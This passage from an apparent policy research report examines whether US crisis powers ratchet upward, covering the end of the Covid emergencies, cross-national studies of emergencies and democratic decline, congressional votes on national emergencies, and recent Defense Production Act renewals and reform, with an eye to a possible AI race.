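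President Biden planned to let both the COVID-19 national emergency and the public health emergency end on May 11, 2023, but Congress ended the national emergency sooner. The House had set aside Representative Gosar's earlier resolutions, but the one he introduced in January passed both houses easily. Biden opposed it but signed it on April 10. The public health emergency ended in May as planned.

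On the same day, border officials lost the power to expel migrants without the usual hearings under a 1944 public health law. They had used it more than two million times since March 2020. Both administrations kept using it long after most other restrictions had ended, and by then many of its supporters were defending it as immigration policy. The 1944 law remains as it was before the pandemic.

The government gave up its main Covid powers within about three years, faster than it gave up the power over prices it took after Pearl Harbor or nearly any power it took during the Cold War. The disease had become less deadly, and nearly everyone had felt the restrictions personally. Little of the new legal authority remains, though Congress has kept extending Medicare's payments for remote visits, which patients and doctors like.

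### The tally

| Power | Reason given | When it ended | What remained | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board | Competing war orders | January 1919 | Experienced officials | Full |
| Federal running of the railroads | Blocked freight | March 1920 | Wider rail regulation | Full |
| Trading with the Enemy Act, section 5(b) | Denying Germany money | Limited to declared wars in 1977 | Most of its foreign side, through IEEPA | Partial |
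| Price control | Wartime inflation | Mostly November 1946 | Rent control in places | Full |
| Plant seizure | Strikes and refusals | June 1947 | A narrower clause in the 1948 draft law | Partial |
| Exclusion and internment | Fear of sabotage | 1945–46; the statute in 1976 | No statute | Full, 30 years late |
| Control of atomic energy | The bomb, then the Soviet Union | Loosened in 1954 and 1964 | Weapons monopoly and secrecy | Partial |
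| Truman's emergency | Korea and world communism | September 1978 | Nothing | Full, 25 years late |
| DPA: requisition, prices, wages, labor disputes, credit | Korea | April and June 1953 | Nothing | Full |
| DPA: priority orders and production finance | Korea | Still in force | A wider definition of national defense | None |
| Export licensing by emergency | An expired statute | Still partly in force | A permanent law since 2018 | None |
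| The 2001 emergencies | Terrorism | In force after the 2025 renewals | Both declarations | None |
| Expiring Patriot Act powers | Terrorism | A few in March 2020 | Fourteen permanent provisions | Partial |
| Covid-19 emergencies | The pandemic | April and May 2023 | Medicare payments for remote visits | Full |

The US government gave back seven of the fourteen powers in the table in full and four in part. This is strong evidence against the popular belief that governments never give powers back, and weaker evidence against Higgs's claim that a full return is rare. But both world wars, the Korean War and September 11 each left at least one important power in law, and only the pandemic came close to leaving none. Counting by crisis is the fairer test of Higgs's model, which is about the total power a government holds after a crisis. On balance, the cases support a modest ratchet effect, in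 which the government gives back most crisis powers and keeps a few useful ones.

The few powers that stayed include most of what a president would want in an AI race: priority orders, money for production, export licensing and control over foreign property. Who bore the burden may explain which powers lasted. Those that ended soonest, such as price control, burdened organized industries or nearly everybody every day, while those that lasted mostly fall on foreigners or on contractors who are paid to comply. This explanation was formed after looking at these cases, so it would need to be tested on others before anyone relied on it.

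Having an end date made crisis powers somewhat more likely to be given back. The railroad law, wartime price control and the lapsed parts of the DPA all had one, while Truman's emergency and the internment statute did not. But Congress may have put end dates on the powers it already disliked, in which case that dislike was the main reason they ended.

The tally also depends on when it is made and how the rows are divided. In 1960, the internment statute and Truman's emergency would both have looked like powers the government had kept. Treating the DPA as a single power, partly returned, would leave six full returns out of thirteen.

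Choosing cases from memory can also bias the list, though less visibly. People remember the powers that lasted because they still run into them. Few remember that President Carter restricted consumer credit in March 1980 and lifted the restrictions that July, or that the law behind them expired in 1982. But some lasting changes are just as easy to miss. In 1943, Congress required employers to withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and hardly anyone now thinks of withholding as a crisis measure. A complete list might therefore show that the government gave back a larger or smaller share of its crisis powers.

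A case history also can't show what would have happened without the crisis. Any government that learned how to build an atomic bomb would have wanted to control the materials, even in peacetime. Federal regulation of railroads was already growing before 1917. But it's hard to imagine Congress giving a president power over private gold without a crisis.

All of these cases also come from one country, where the president can veto bills and Congress often finds it easier to do nothing. Britain has no such veto, and its Parliament can dismiss the ministers who hold emergency powers. Britain still rationed food until 1954, although it was much poorer than the United States and had better reasons to keep rationing.

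## Statistical studies: government growth and democratic decline after emergencies

Fourteen hand-picked powers from one country are too few to establish a general pattern. Statistical studies cover many more crises. Some track a government's spending, taxes or rules over decades or centuries and look for lasting jumps. Others compare countries to see whether democracy weakens after a government declares a state of emergency. Hardly any count legal powers, so most of their results are only indirect evidence about the ratchet effect.

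### Government spending after wars and slumps

Rasler and Thompson (1985), in *War Making and State Making*, assembled spending and tax figures for Britain from 1700, the United States from 1792, France from 1815 and Japan from 1878, all to about 1980. They analyzed these with Box-Tiao models, in which the researcher first estimates how a series normally changes from year to year, based on its own past, and then adds a term for the effect of war.

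Suppose a war adds 10 units to yearly spending. If half of the addition carries over each year, it shrinks to 5, then 2.5, and soon disappears. If all of it carries over, spending stays 10 units higher than it would have been without the war. The researcher checks which pattern fits the spending figures better.

Rasler and Thompson found that global wars, the long contests among leading powers such as the two world wars, tended to raise spending and taxes abruptly and permanently. Most smaller wars between states had only a temporary effect. The permanent rises appeared in both civilian and military spending, including before 1900, when no country had much of a welfare state. Rasler and Thompson warn that the pattern does not hold everywhere, but their findings are still good evidence that spending ratchets up after very large wars and suggest that it does not after ordinary ones.

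The method assumes that each series would have continued its earlier pattern without the war. If something else made spending grow faster at about the same time, the estimated effect of the war would wrongly include that extra growth.

Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, raises roughly this objection about the United States. On a chart of federal spending since 1800, the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression all seem to leave spending at a higher level. Holcombe then corrected for war-related spending and for serial correlation, the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the last, which makes two consecutive years weaker evidence than two independent observations. After these corrections, only the First World War and the Depression showed a clear ratchet.

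Both crises came at about the time of a lasting change in how fast federal spending grew. In Higgs's model, growth resumes at about its old rate after a crisis, but Holcombe found that the rate had risen early in the twentieth century, and he thought the more interesting puzzle was why. The crises may not explain the rise. The federal income tax, for example, dates from 1913, before the United States entered either world war.

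Someone who accepts Higgs's theory can answer that a large peacetime military is a result of the Second World War, so excluding war-related spending excludes part of the ratchet. That seems to me a correct reading of the theory, but it doesn't support the claim that wars enlarge civilian government. Spending figures also can't rule out Higgs's suggestion that crises speed up ordinary growth, because the figures would look the same whether or not he is right.

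Milder crises may also leave government spending higher. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2004), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, studied members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1975 to 1998. Government spending rose as a share of national income during recessions and fell only part of the way back during recoveries. In their model, which also accounts for long-run influences on spending, this ratchet explains part of the long-term rise in the share. But the share rises in a recession partly because income falls, and governments can pay more unemployment benefits without emergency powers.

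### Why a budget is a poor guide to legal power

Higgs's distinction between the size and scope of government implies that spending can overstate or understate a government's powers. Veterans' pensions keep a budget high for decades after a war without giving officials authority over anyone. The Defense Production Act's fund received less than 0.01 percent of federal spending in the ten years to 2019, so a study of budgets would show almost no change if Congress repealed the act or doubled its reach.

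In a later article on federal growth, Holcombe similarly notes that the usual picture of a nearly static nineteenth-century government becomes doubtful once regulation counts as part of government.

Counting rules should therefore come closer to measuring what Higgs meant. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* uses yearly counts of regulatory restrictions in each American state, beginning in 2018. States with more restrictions were more likely to close businesses and order people to stay at home during the pandemic. Restrictions grew by 0.41 percent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 percent between 2020 and 2021. At those rates, a state with 100,000 restrictions in 2019 would have had about 101,133 in 2021.

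Most of the growth was in Democratic states, and differences in income and population did not explain the gap between the parties. This fits Higgs's view that the prevailing ideology affects how a government responds to a crisis, but it also fits the simpler view that Democratic states regulate more with or without a crisis.

The study treats the growth as evidence of a ratchet effect, but its figures end in 2021, before the pandemic was over, so they cannot show how much of the growth remained afterwards. The series starts in 2018, so it includes only one year of ordinary growth for comparison, which is far too little to establish a trend. Counting rules also gives a trivial reporting duty the same weight as a power to close every restaurant. The study shows little more than that rules accumulated slightly faster as the pandemic continued.

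### Democracies under a state of emergency

Nine out of ten national constitutions provide for a state of emergency. Declaring one usually shifts power from the legislature and the courts to the executive and lets it suspend some individual rights. Such a declaration goes further than declaring a national emergency in the United States.

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 to see whether democracies decline more often under states of emergency. They measured decline using ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which asks more than 3,000 experts to assess individual countries. The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. Lührmann and Rooney matched these cases with data on declared emergencies from two existing sources.

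The first edition of *Autocratization by Decree* found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. The second edition (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) put the figure at 75 percent for the same number of countries and the same years. Both editions found a higher risk of decline under emergencies, but a change of that size suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis.

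Their summary for general readers, Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), adds that 86 percent of democracies that declined significantly during an emergency went on to collapse. Collapse is almost as common in serious democratic declines generally. Between 1900 and 2019, 77 of 96 such episodes, or about 80 percent, ended in a breakdown. The periods and definitions differ, but the comparison suggests that an emergency adds little to the danger once a decline is under way.

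The ratings may also be biased, because an expert who assesses a country knows whether its president has declared an emergency and may mark the country down for that reason alone. Some of the connection between emergencies and democratic decline could come from the scoring.

### When the emergency is a symptom

The larger difficulty is that leaders who already want more power have a reason to declare emergencies. Their countries would then have both emergencies and democratic decline, even if the emergencies didn't cause the decline. A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be.

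Suppose that 100 of 1,000 democracies have leaders determined to take more power. Fifty of those leaders declare an emergency, as do 200 of the other 900. Suppose also that emergencies have no effect on whether a democracy declines. With or without one, one in five democracies declines under a leader determined to take more power, and one in fifty under any other leader.

| Leader | Declines under an emergency | Declines without one |
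|---|---|---|
| Set on taking power | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Not set on taking power | 4 of 200 | 14 of 700 |
| All | 14 of 250 (5.6%) | 24 of 750 (3.2%) |

In this example, decline is 75 percent more common under an emergency, the same figure as in the 2020 edition, although the emergencies caused none of it. A figure of this size is therefore easy to produce without any causal effect, but this does not show that Lührmann and Rooney are wrong. The comparison can also understate the harm. If secure democracies declare most of their emergencies after floods and storms, including those cases will hide the damage that other emergencies do.

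Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this problem in 2019, comparing an emergency to a fever that may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it sicker. They controlled for other influences, including economic development and inequality. These controls help to the extent that ambitious leaders are found in poor or unequal countries, but they help little when two countries have similar levels of development and inequality and only one has a president who plans to stay in office for life.

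Turkey shows that an emergency can be both a symptom and a cause of democratic decline. Tortolini (2026), in *State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding*, dates the decline of Turkish democracy from 2011, five years before a failed coup led President Erdoğan to declare an emergency. So the emergency cannot have started the decline. But Erdoğan then used emergency decrees to expand his power and suppress opponents. According to Good Authority, his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. He probably could not have done this so quickly under ordinary law.

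A leader's intentions and powers therefore both matter. The useful comparison is between equally ambitious leaders with and without emergency powers, but nobody can observe intentions well enough to make it directly.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines emergency powers and democratic decline in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. It distinguishes formal emergency powers from other extraordinary powers that work in the same way, and from rhetoric that presents ordinary measures as urgent. In Venezuela, a temporary law allowed Hugo Chávez to issue 49 decrees without requiring a state of emergency. The cases help explain how emergencies can weaken democracy, but they cannot show how often this happens, because the study selected countries that had already suffered a substantial decline. The institute says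 that many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down.

### Earthquakes, coups and constitutions

One way around the problem is to study crises that no politician could have arranged. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done this in a long series of studies, which they bring together in *State of Emergency* (2024). They separate natural disasters, which strike whoever is in office, from terrorism and political turmoil, which a government's own conduct may provoke.

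In *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2015) introduced a six-part index of how much emergency power each constitution offers. In the version they later used to study disasters, three parts cover how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must agree, and on what grounds. The other three cover the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. Each part gets a score from 0 to 1.

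This work includes one of the few direct measures of legal power over time, and that power does appear to ratchet upward. Seventeen countries had dropped their constitutional emergency provisions, and all except Austria adopted new ones, usually soon afterwards. The grounds for declaring an emergency also multiplied. In 1950, about 7 percent of emergency constitutions named a national disaster as a reason, and by 2011 a third did. But checks became more common too, as the share that required someone else to approve a declaration rose from 44 to 56 percent. A country can also keep a provision for future crises without continuing to use it after a crisis ends.

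For natural disasters, Bjørnskov and Voigt used up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, counting only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand. In simplified form, they estimated:

log(deaths) = a + b × log(people affected) + c × (emergency powers) + other factors

The other factors included income, population, type of government and deaths in the previous year. If emergency powers save lives, c should be negative. For the powers a government gains, c was positive, meaning that among disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more extra powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this result. In more serious disasters, governments with greater emergency powers also committed more abuses such as torture and political killing.

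Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments misuse emergency powers and that granting more of them is ineffective. The evidence supports a warning against assuming that more power means a better response, but I doubt it establishes that the powers cause harm. Whether the government had actually declared an emergency made no clear difference, which is odd if emergency powers were causing harm.

Even if earthquakes strike at random, countries don't adopt their constitutions that way. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked whether disaster-prone countries had written stronger emergency powers into their constitutions and found no sign of it in these data. In their 2015 draft, however, they found stronger emergency powers in countries with a recent history of coups. Such countries may have brutal or incompetent governments for other reasons, and those governments would handle an earthquake badly under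 any constitution. Earlier studies of the effect of emergency provisions also produced conflicting results. In 1996 the political scientist Christian Davenport found less repression where constitutions provided for emergencies, while Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe later found more abuse where the provisions restrained the executive more tightly.

Terrorism is harder to study, because a government that fears more attacks is more likely to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, found this pattern in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Repression rose substantially once an emergency began, and countries already under one were more likely to suffer further attacks. Emergencies may fail to prevent attacks, or governments may declare them when they correctly expect more violence. Governments also declared fewer emergencies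 in election years, probably because they thought emergencies would be unpopular. This offers some hope that voters can restrain these powers.

Legal obstacles seem to restrain governments more when they have less at stake. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that where a constitution makes emergencies easier to declare, governments declare more of them after natural disasters but not after political turmoil. A government that believes it is fighting for survival may declare an emergency however difficult the constitution makes it.

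In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers, or continued it past the constitutional time limit. Unlawful emergencies were more common in autocracies and where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration. They were also more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Perhaps governments that cannot get the votes go ahead without them, which would be a problem for Ackerman's plan to require ever larger majorities.

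The difference between disasters and turmoil appears within stable democracies too. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. It found democratic decline associated with emergencies over domestic man-made events, but not with those over natural disasters. If declaring an emergency weakened democracy by itself, both kinds should have been associated with decline. The result suggests that the political conflict behind an emergency causes much of the decline. It could also mean that governments use fewer and milder powers after a flood than after a riot.

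Bryan Rooney's dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, applies a stricter method to the related question of whether strong emergency powers make democracies more likely to enter international conflicts. It covers 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments since 1816. Reverse causation is again a concern, because a country that expects a war may strengthen its emergency powers first. Rooney therefore uses an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. His instrument is how specific a constitution is, which helps predict how strong its emergency powers are.

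Rooney finds that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to stir up conflict. The result assumes that detailed constitutions are connected with war only through emergency powers. This is doubtful, since countries often write long, detailed constitutions after an upheaval, which can also lead to war. But if Rooney is right, a leader with strong emergency powers would have less reason to calm a dangerous competition between states.

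### How often freedoms return

None of these results shows how long the effects of an emergency last. The closest to a direct test is Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, a chapter of their book that covers 850 emergencies. They measured how long each country took to return to its earlier level of civil liberties and institutional quality. A fair share of countries recovered very quickly, others took a long time, and some may never have recovered. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency.

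This is better evidence for the ratchet effect than the 75 percent figure, because it follows countries after the crisis. It also suggests that limiting what a government gains from an emergency may matter as much as setting a date for the emergency to end. But the countries that grant the most power may differ from the rest in other ways, as the history of coups suggests.

The chapter's benchmark is also the level before the emergency, which raises the trend problem. A country whose freedoms were already shrinking might never return to that level, even if the emergency had no effect.

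Lührmann and Rooney suggest that even after an election removes the leader responsible, the new government might keep the extra power because it also finds it useful while establishing control. Countries seem to find it difficult to recover lost democracy. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, counted 25 countries where democracy had declined under elected governments since 1990. Only four had recovered their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. Most of these declines had causes other than a state of emergency, so the count is better evidence about lost democracy than about emergency powers.

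### Covid-19 as a test of many governments at once

By May 2020, 99 governments had declared states of emergency over COVID-19. The pandemic is a better natural experiment than most crises because the same virus reached countries whether or not their leaders wanted more power. But leaders still chose how to respond, so their motives can still bias comparisons between countries.

Lührmann and colleagues at V-Dem (2020) judged that 48 countries had a high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic and another 34 a medium risk. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) scored the responses of 144 governments from 0 to 1 for violations of democratic standards, such as discrimination, police abuse, restrictions on the press and emergency measures with no time limit. Proportionate and temporary restrictions, which can include school closures, do not count as violations.

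The average fell from 0.24 in the spring of 2020 to 0.18 a year later. The number of countries with major violations fell from 37 to 19, and the number with none doubled from 17 to 34. Courts contributed to the improvement in some countries. When the prime minister of Lesotho suspended parliament, the High Court ruled against him and parliament went back to work. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele defied similar rulings, and his allies later removed the judges.

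Kolvani and colleagues concluded that the worst fears had not come true, although many countries still had measures with no end date. Their data end in June 2021, before most governments had lifted their restrictions. Like the count of American state rules, the data cover what governments did during the crisis but not what remained after it.

Broader measures of democracy are less encouraging. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* cites the Economist Intelligence Unit's global score, which fell in 2020 and again in 2021, when it dropped from 5.37 to 5.28 out of 10, then the lowest since the index began in 2006. Restrictions on movement and assembly lower the score even when they are sensible, so some decline was inevitable. But the score did not recover when the restrictions ended, and by 2024 it had fallen to 5.17.

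But democracy was already declining before the pandemic. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* cites V-Dem's assessments that the pandemic did not add to the global decline in 2020 and had only a limited effect in 2021. The pandemic did deepen weaknesses that some countries already had. The trend problem seen with government spending also applies here, because the freedom score stayed low but probably would have done so without the pandemic.

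Outcomes varied widely between countries. South Africa ended its state of disaster in April 2022 and its last Covid regulations that June. According to *Public health and democratic governance*, the health minister proposed permanent rules for future epidemics but dropped them after a hostile public response. The Israel Democracy Institute recounts how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary went from an emergency over migration to one over Covid and then one over the war in Ukraine. The government's emergency powers often had little to do with the current crisis.

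Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *This Time is Different?*, found that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the press. They also found that some governments issued executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency. A study that counts only declared emergencies will miss these cases, perhaps most often where a leader wants to avoid attention.

### Whether older democracies are safer

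Established democracies did better during the pandemic by most indicators. International IDEA's *Taking Stock of Global Democratic Trends Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports worrying measures in 90 percent of non-democracies and 43 percent of democracies. Most of these democracies were already in trouble. According to the research review *COVID-19 and democracy*, Jacek Lewkowicz and colleagues found a lower risk of democratic decline where elections and the rule of law were stronger. Cassani found that the pandemic widened the gap in freedom between democracies and autocracies.

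In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, the reverse of the pattern in their earlier work on 853 declarations. A stronger rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions were both associated with a higher risk. Perhaps unlawful acts are easier to identify where independent courts rule on them. A frightened but well-meaning government may also break its constitution for a few months and then stop, which would not show up as democratic decline. The two sets of results can therefore both be correct, but the newer one weakens the case for assuming that old democracies follow their own emergency rules.

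A democracy's age alone is weak protection against decline. All five countries in the Israeli study had been democracies for at least 15 years before their decline began. When President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, a large public protest and the speed of parliament's staff helped stop him within hours. Peltz found that independent high courts and opposition parties able to investigate the government made abuse less likely, but even a country that has held elections for a long time can lose these institutions.

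The United States is hard to fit into any of this research. At least one national emergency has been in force there in every year since 1979, mostly to support sanctions. A dataset that counts these emergencies has no normal American years for comparison, while one that excludes them omits most of the emergency powers that presidents use. Lührmann and Rooney thought that President Trump's 2019 declaration at the Mexican border raised real risks for American democracy, though they acknowledged that it was much more robust than Turkey's. Their statistical result is an average for 60 countries, so it doesn't show how large those risks were.

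### Bigger government and weaker democracy are separate outcomes

Both kinds of study find that the effects depend heavily on the type of crisis. Global wars left lasting changes in budgets, but most smaller wars did not. Political turmoil damaged democracy more than storms and earthquakes did, at least in established democracies. The studies also find that spending falls after most wars and that many countries regain their freedoms soon after an emergency.

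The studies disagree about which countries are most at risk. Rasler and Thompson found permanent government growth in old, rich states, while the comparisons of democracies mostly find the greatest danger in states with weak courts and flawed elections. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because government growth and democratic decline can occur separately. Britain came out of the Second World War with a much larger state and remained a democracy. Higgs's theory is about economic power, so the 75 percent figure is poor evidence for it, nor does the survival of British democracy count much against it.

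No study in either group covers an emergency that a government justified by a technology race. The constitutional data that Bjørnskov and Voigt use list war, internal security, disaster, economic emergency, threats to the constitution and "general danger" as grounds, and an AI race would probably fall under the last of these. It would resemble political turmoil in that the government itself would decide whether the crisis existed. But there would be no obvious group of domestic opponents to arrest, so the results for turmoil may overstate the danger to elections and civil liberties. Those results would also miss government control over chips and electricity, because the main US laws that allow such control do not require the kind of declaration these datasets record.

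## Congress and the courts: how often emergency powers have been cut back

International datasets fit the United States badly, but the American legal record is detailed enough to determine directly how many national emergencies presidents have declared since the National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976, who ended them, and how often Congress or a court made a president give up emergency powers.

### Who ends national emergencies

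Most national emergencies rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Casey and Rennack counted 69 of these up to January 15, 2024, and 39 were still in force. The median one, President Obama's emergency over Ukraine, dated from March 2014 and was just under ten years old. The oldest, over Iran, had lasted 44 years. A few other emergencies used different statutes, for example to call up troops or build a border wall. President Trump declared at least six more emergencies in 2025, including ones over energy, drug cartels and the trade deficit.

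Presidents ended all 30 of the IEEPA emergencies that have closed, either by order or by not renewing them, often after the problem had eased. Ronald Reagan declared an emergency over Nicaragua in 1985, and George H. W. Bush ended it in March 1990, a few weeks after the Sandinista government lost an election. Barack Obama ended emergencies over Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire years after their civil wars.

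The share of emergencies still in force exaggerates how long they last, because the newest ones have had little time to end. Only five of the 39 dated from before 2000, although presidents had declared more than twenty under IEEPA by then. So most of the older emergencies ended, as Posner and Vermeule would expect. But some ended only formally, because a later declaration took over the same controls.

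A change of president can also end an emergency. In 2020 Trump declared one over foreign equipment in the power grid and another over dependence on China for critical minerals, and both lapsed under President Biden. Both concerned a rival's hold on an industry, so they are closer to an AI race than most sanctions are. But the next president can easily bring an emergency back. Biden ended one over the International Criminal Court in April 2021, and Trump declared a new one in February 2025.

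### When Congress votes

Congress has ended one national emergency since 1976, the one for Covid-19.

The NEA's fast track may have worked once without a vote. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush used a national emergency to suspend a law that sets minimum wages on federal construction projects. Representative George Miller introduced a resolution that would have forced the House to vote, and Bush restored the wage law before the vote could take place.

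The main votes since 2019 are these:

| Emergency | Votes to end it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Border wall, early 2019 | House 245–182, Senate 59–41 | Vetoed |
| Border wall, September 2019 | Senate 54–41, House 236–174 | Vetoed |
| Covid-19, March 2022 | Senate 48–47 | No House vote |
| Covid-19, November 2022 | Senate 62–36 | No House vote |
| Covid-19, early 2023 | House 229–197, Senate 68–23 | Signed |
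| Energy, February 2025 | Senate 47–52 | Failed |
| Tariffs on Canada, April 2025 | Senate 51–48 | No House vote at the time |
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2025 | Senate 49–49 | Failed |
| Tariffs on Brazil, October 2025 | Senate 52–48 | No House vote at the time |
| Tariffs on Canada, October 2025 | Senate 50–46 | No House vote at the time |
| Worldwide tariffs, October 2025 | Senate 51–47 | No House vote at the time |
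| Tariffs on Canada, February 2026 | House 219–211 | The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs nine days later |

Trump declared the border wall emergency because Congress would not give him as much money for the wall as he wanted. The declaration let him take $3.6 billion from military construction projects. Twelve Republican senators voted to end the emergency in March 2019, but Congress failed to override Trump's vetoes, and it lasted until Biden ended it on his first day in office.

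House leaders blocked most of the 2025 tariff votes by using House rules to declare that days would not count toward the NEA's deadline for a vote. In February 2026 they tried to extend this arrangement and lost by 214 to 217, after three Republicans joined the Democrats. The House voted on the Canadian tariffs the next day.

Majorities in both houses of Congress have voted to end three emergencies: those declared for the border wall, Covid-19 and the tariffs on Canada. Only the Covid-19 vote succeeded. The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the possibility of a veto. Under that rule, the border wall emergency would have ended in March 2019, and the Canadian one would probably have ended by early 2026.

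But none of these votes concerned a sanctions program, and sanctions account for most of the emergencies in force. The veto can explain why a few disputed emergencies survived, but the rest seem to have lasted mainly because few members of Congress wanted to end them.

### Fifty-three renewals and two lapses

Unlike a national emergency, most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) expires unless both houses of Congress vote to renew it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, about one every seventeen months, and at least two lapses in the past forty years.

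The first of those lapses ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and covered all of the Gulf War. Priority orders for the military continued during the lapse. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush told agencies to issue them under other laws, including the clause on military supplies in the 1948 draft law. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders still cite that clause alongside the DPA. An expiry date is less likely to end a power that has a second legal basis, as the history of export controls also suggests.

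The Defense Production Act lapsed for the second time on October 1, 2025. Its expiry date fell on the last day of the government's budget year, and when Congress failed to agree on a budget, the government shut down and the act was not renewed until November. Hardly anyone in Congress had been trying to end the act.

Renewals of the act have become much shorter. The 2014 renewal lasted five years and the 2018 renewal lasted six. The law that ended the shutdown extended the act only until January 30, 2026, and the defense bill of December 2025 then extended it to September 30, 2026.

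The latest extension, to December 11, lasts ten weeks. It is a single sentence in H.R. 6500, a bill that began as an extension of trade preferences for African countries and was later used to keep the government open. The sentence changes only the date in the DPA's sunset clause, according to the final text in the Congressional Record (2026). The neighboring sections extend a food aid program and the fees for regulating toxic chemicals. The Senate passed the bill by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. The president signed it on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

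These majorities are weak evidence of support for the DPA, because a member who wanted the act to expire would have had to vote against funding the government. Including a renewal in a larger bill makes it hard for members to consider separately whether they still want the power.

Other disputes have complicated a longer renewal of the DPA. The defense bill that the House passed in July 2026, by 216 votes to 212, would have renewed it through 2031 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). According to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, most Democrats voted against the bill because of the war in Iran, and House Republicans had arranged to attach a voter ID measure before sending it to the Senate. Senate Democrats had blocked their own chamber's version a week earlier, also over Iran.

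On December 3, eight days before the DPA was due to expire, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward a year-end package. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes a plan to combine another stopgap budget with the defense bill. Either part could renew the DPA. If the talks fail, the act could lapse again without anyone arguing that the country no longer needs it.

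Short extensions of the Defense Production Act (DPA) give members of Congress more time to work on amendments, while long ones take up less of Congress's time, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the executive branch has not waited for Congress to decide what the act is for. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included about $30.4 billion for DPA programs, more than twice the approximately $13.1 billion that Congress had provided since 2020, by the Congressional Research Service's count.

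### A bill that would tie the DPA to emergencies

The approaching deadline prompted one serious attempt at reform. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 7688 in February 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 and sent it to the full House in April. Davidson then proposed adding it to the defense bill, as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) shows.

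The bill's most important change would limit certain powers under Title I, which covers priority orders and allocation. A president could use these powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

It is unclear how many powers this condition would cover. The Congressional Research Service reads it, like the existing findings about scarcity, as applying to priority orders generally. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts it in the same subsection as those findings, and that subsection covers only control of a civilian market. Read literally, the bill would require a president to have a declaration to ration AI chips among all buyers, but not to put a Pentagon order ahead of a commercial one. The literal reading seems stronger, though a court might give weight to how Congress understood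 the condition.

The limit would remove little power in practice under the literal reading, because no president has controlled a civilian market under Title I since the Cold War. Under the broader reading, the bill would be the largest cut to the DPA since 1953. It would also give every president a reason to keep an emergency in force, since the Defense Department would otherwise lose a tool it uses routinely.

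That is an odd result for a bill meant to restrain the president. In the 1952 steel seizure case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the framers of the Constitution probably suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." Declaring an emergency to keep military orders moving would also make more than a hundred powers in other statutes available to the president.

Supporters can answer that a declaration is at least public and that opponents can try to force a vote to end it. Neither is true of a priority order, which most people never hear about.

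The bill would also limit a president's control of a civilian market to one year, plus 180 days after personally reporting to Congress that national defense required it, and a declaration could not extend that limit. In a competition with no agreed end, a time limit like this would probably restrain a president more than a requirement to declare an emergency. The text does not specify whether a president could let the controls end and then start them again.

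In Title III, the bill would remove a reason to declare an emergency. The president currently needs Congress's approval for purchases and subsidies above $50 million, but can waive that requirement in a declared emergency or by finding that a shortage would severely impair national defense. Biden used this waiver in 2023, and Trump used it for energy projects in April 2026. The bill would abolish both the waiver and the approval requirement. Officials would only have to notify two committees of spending above $100 million.

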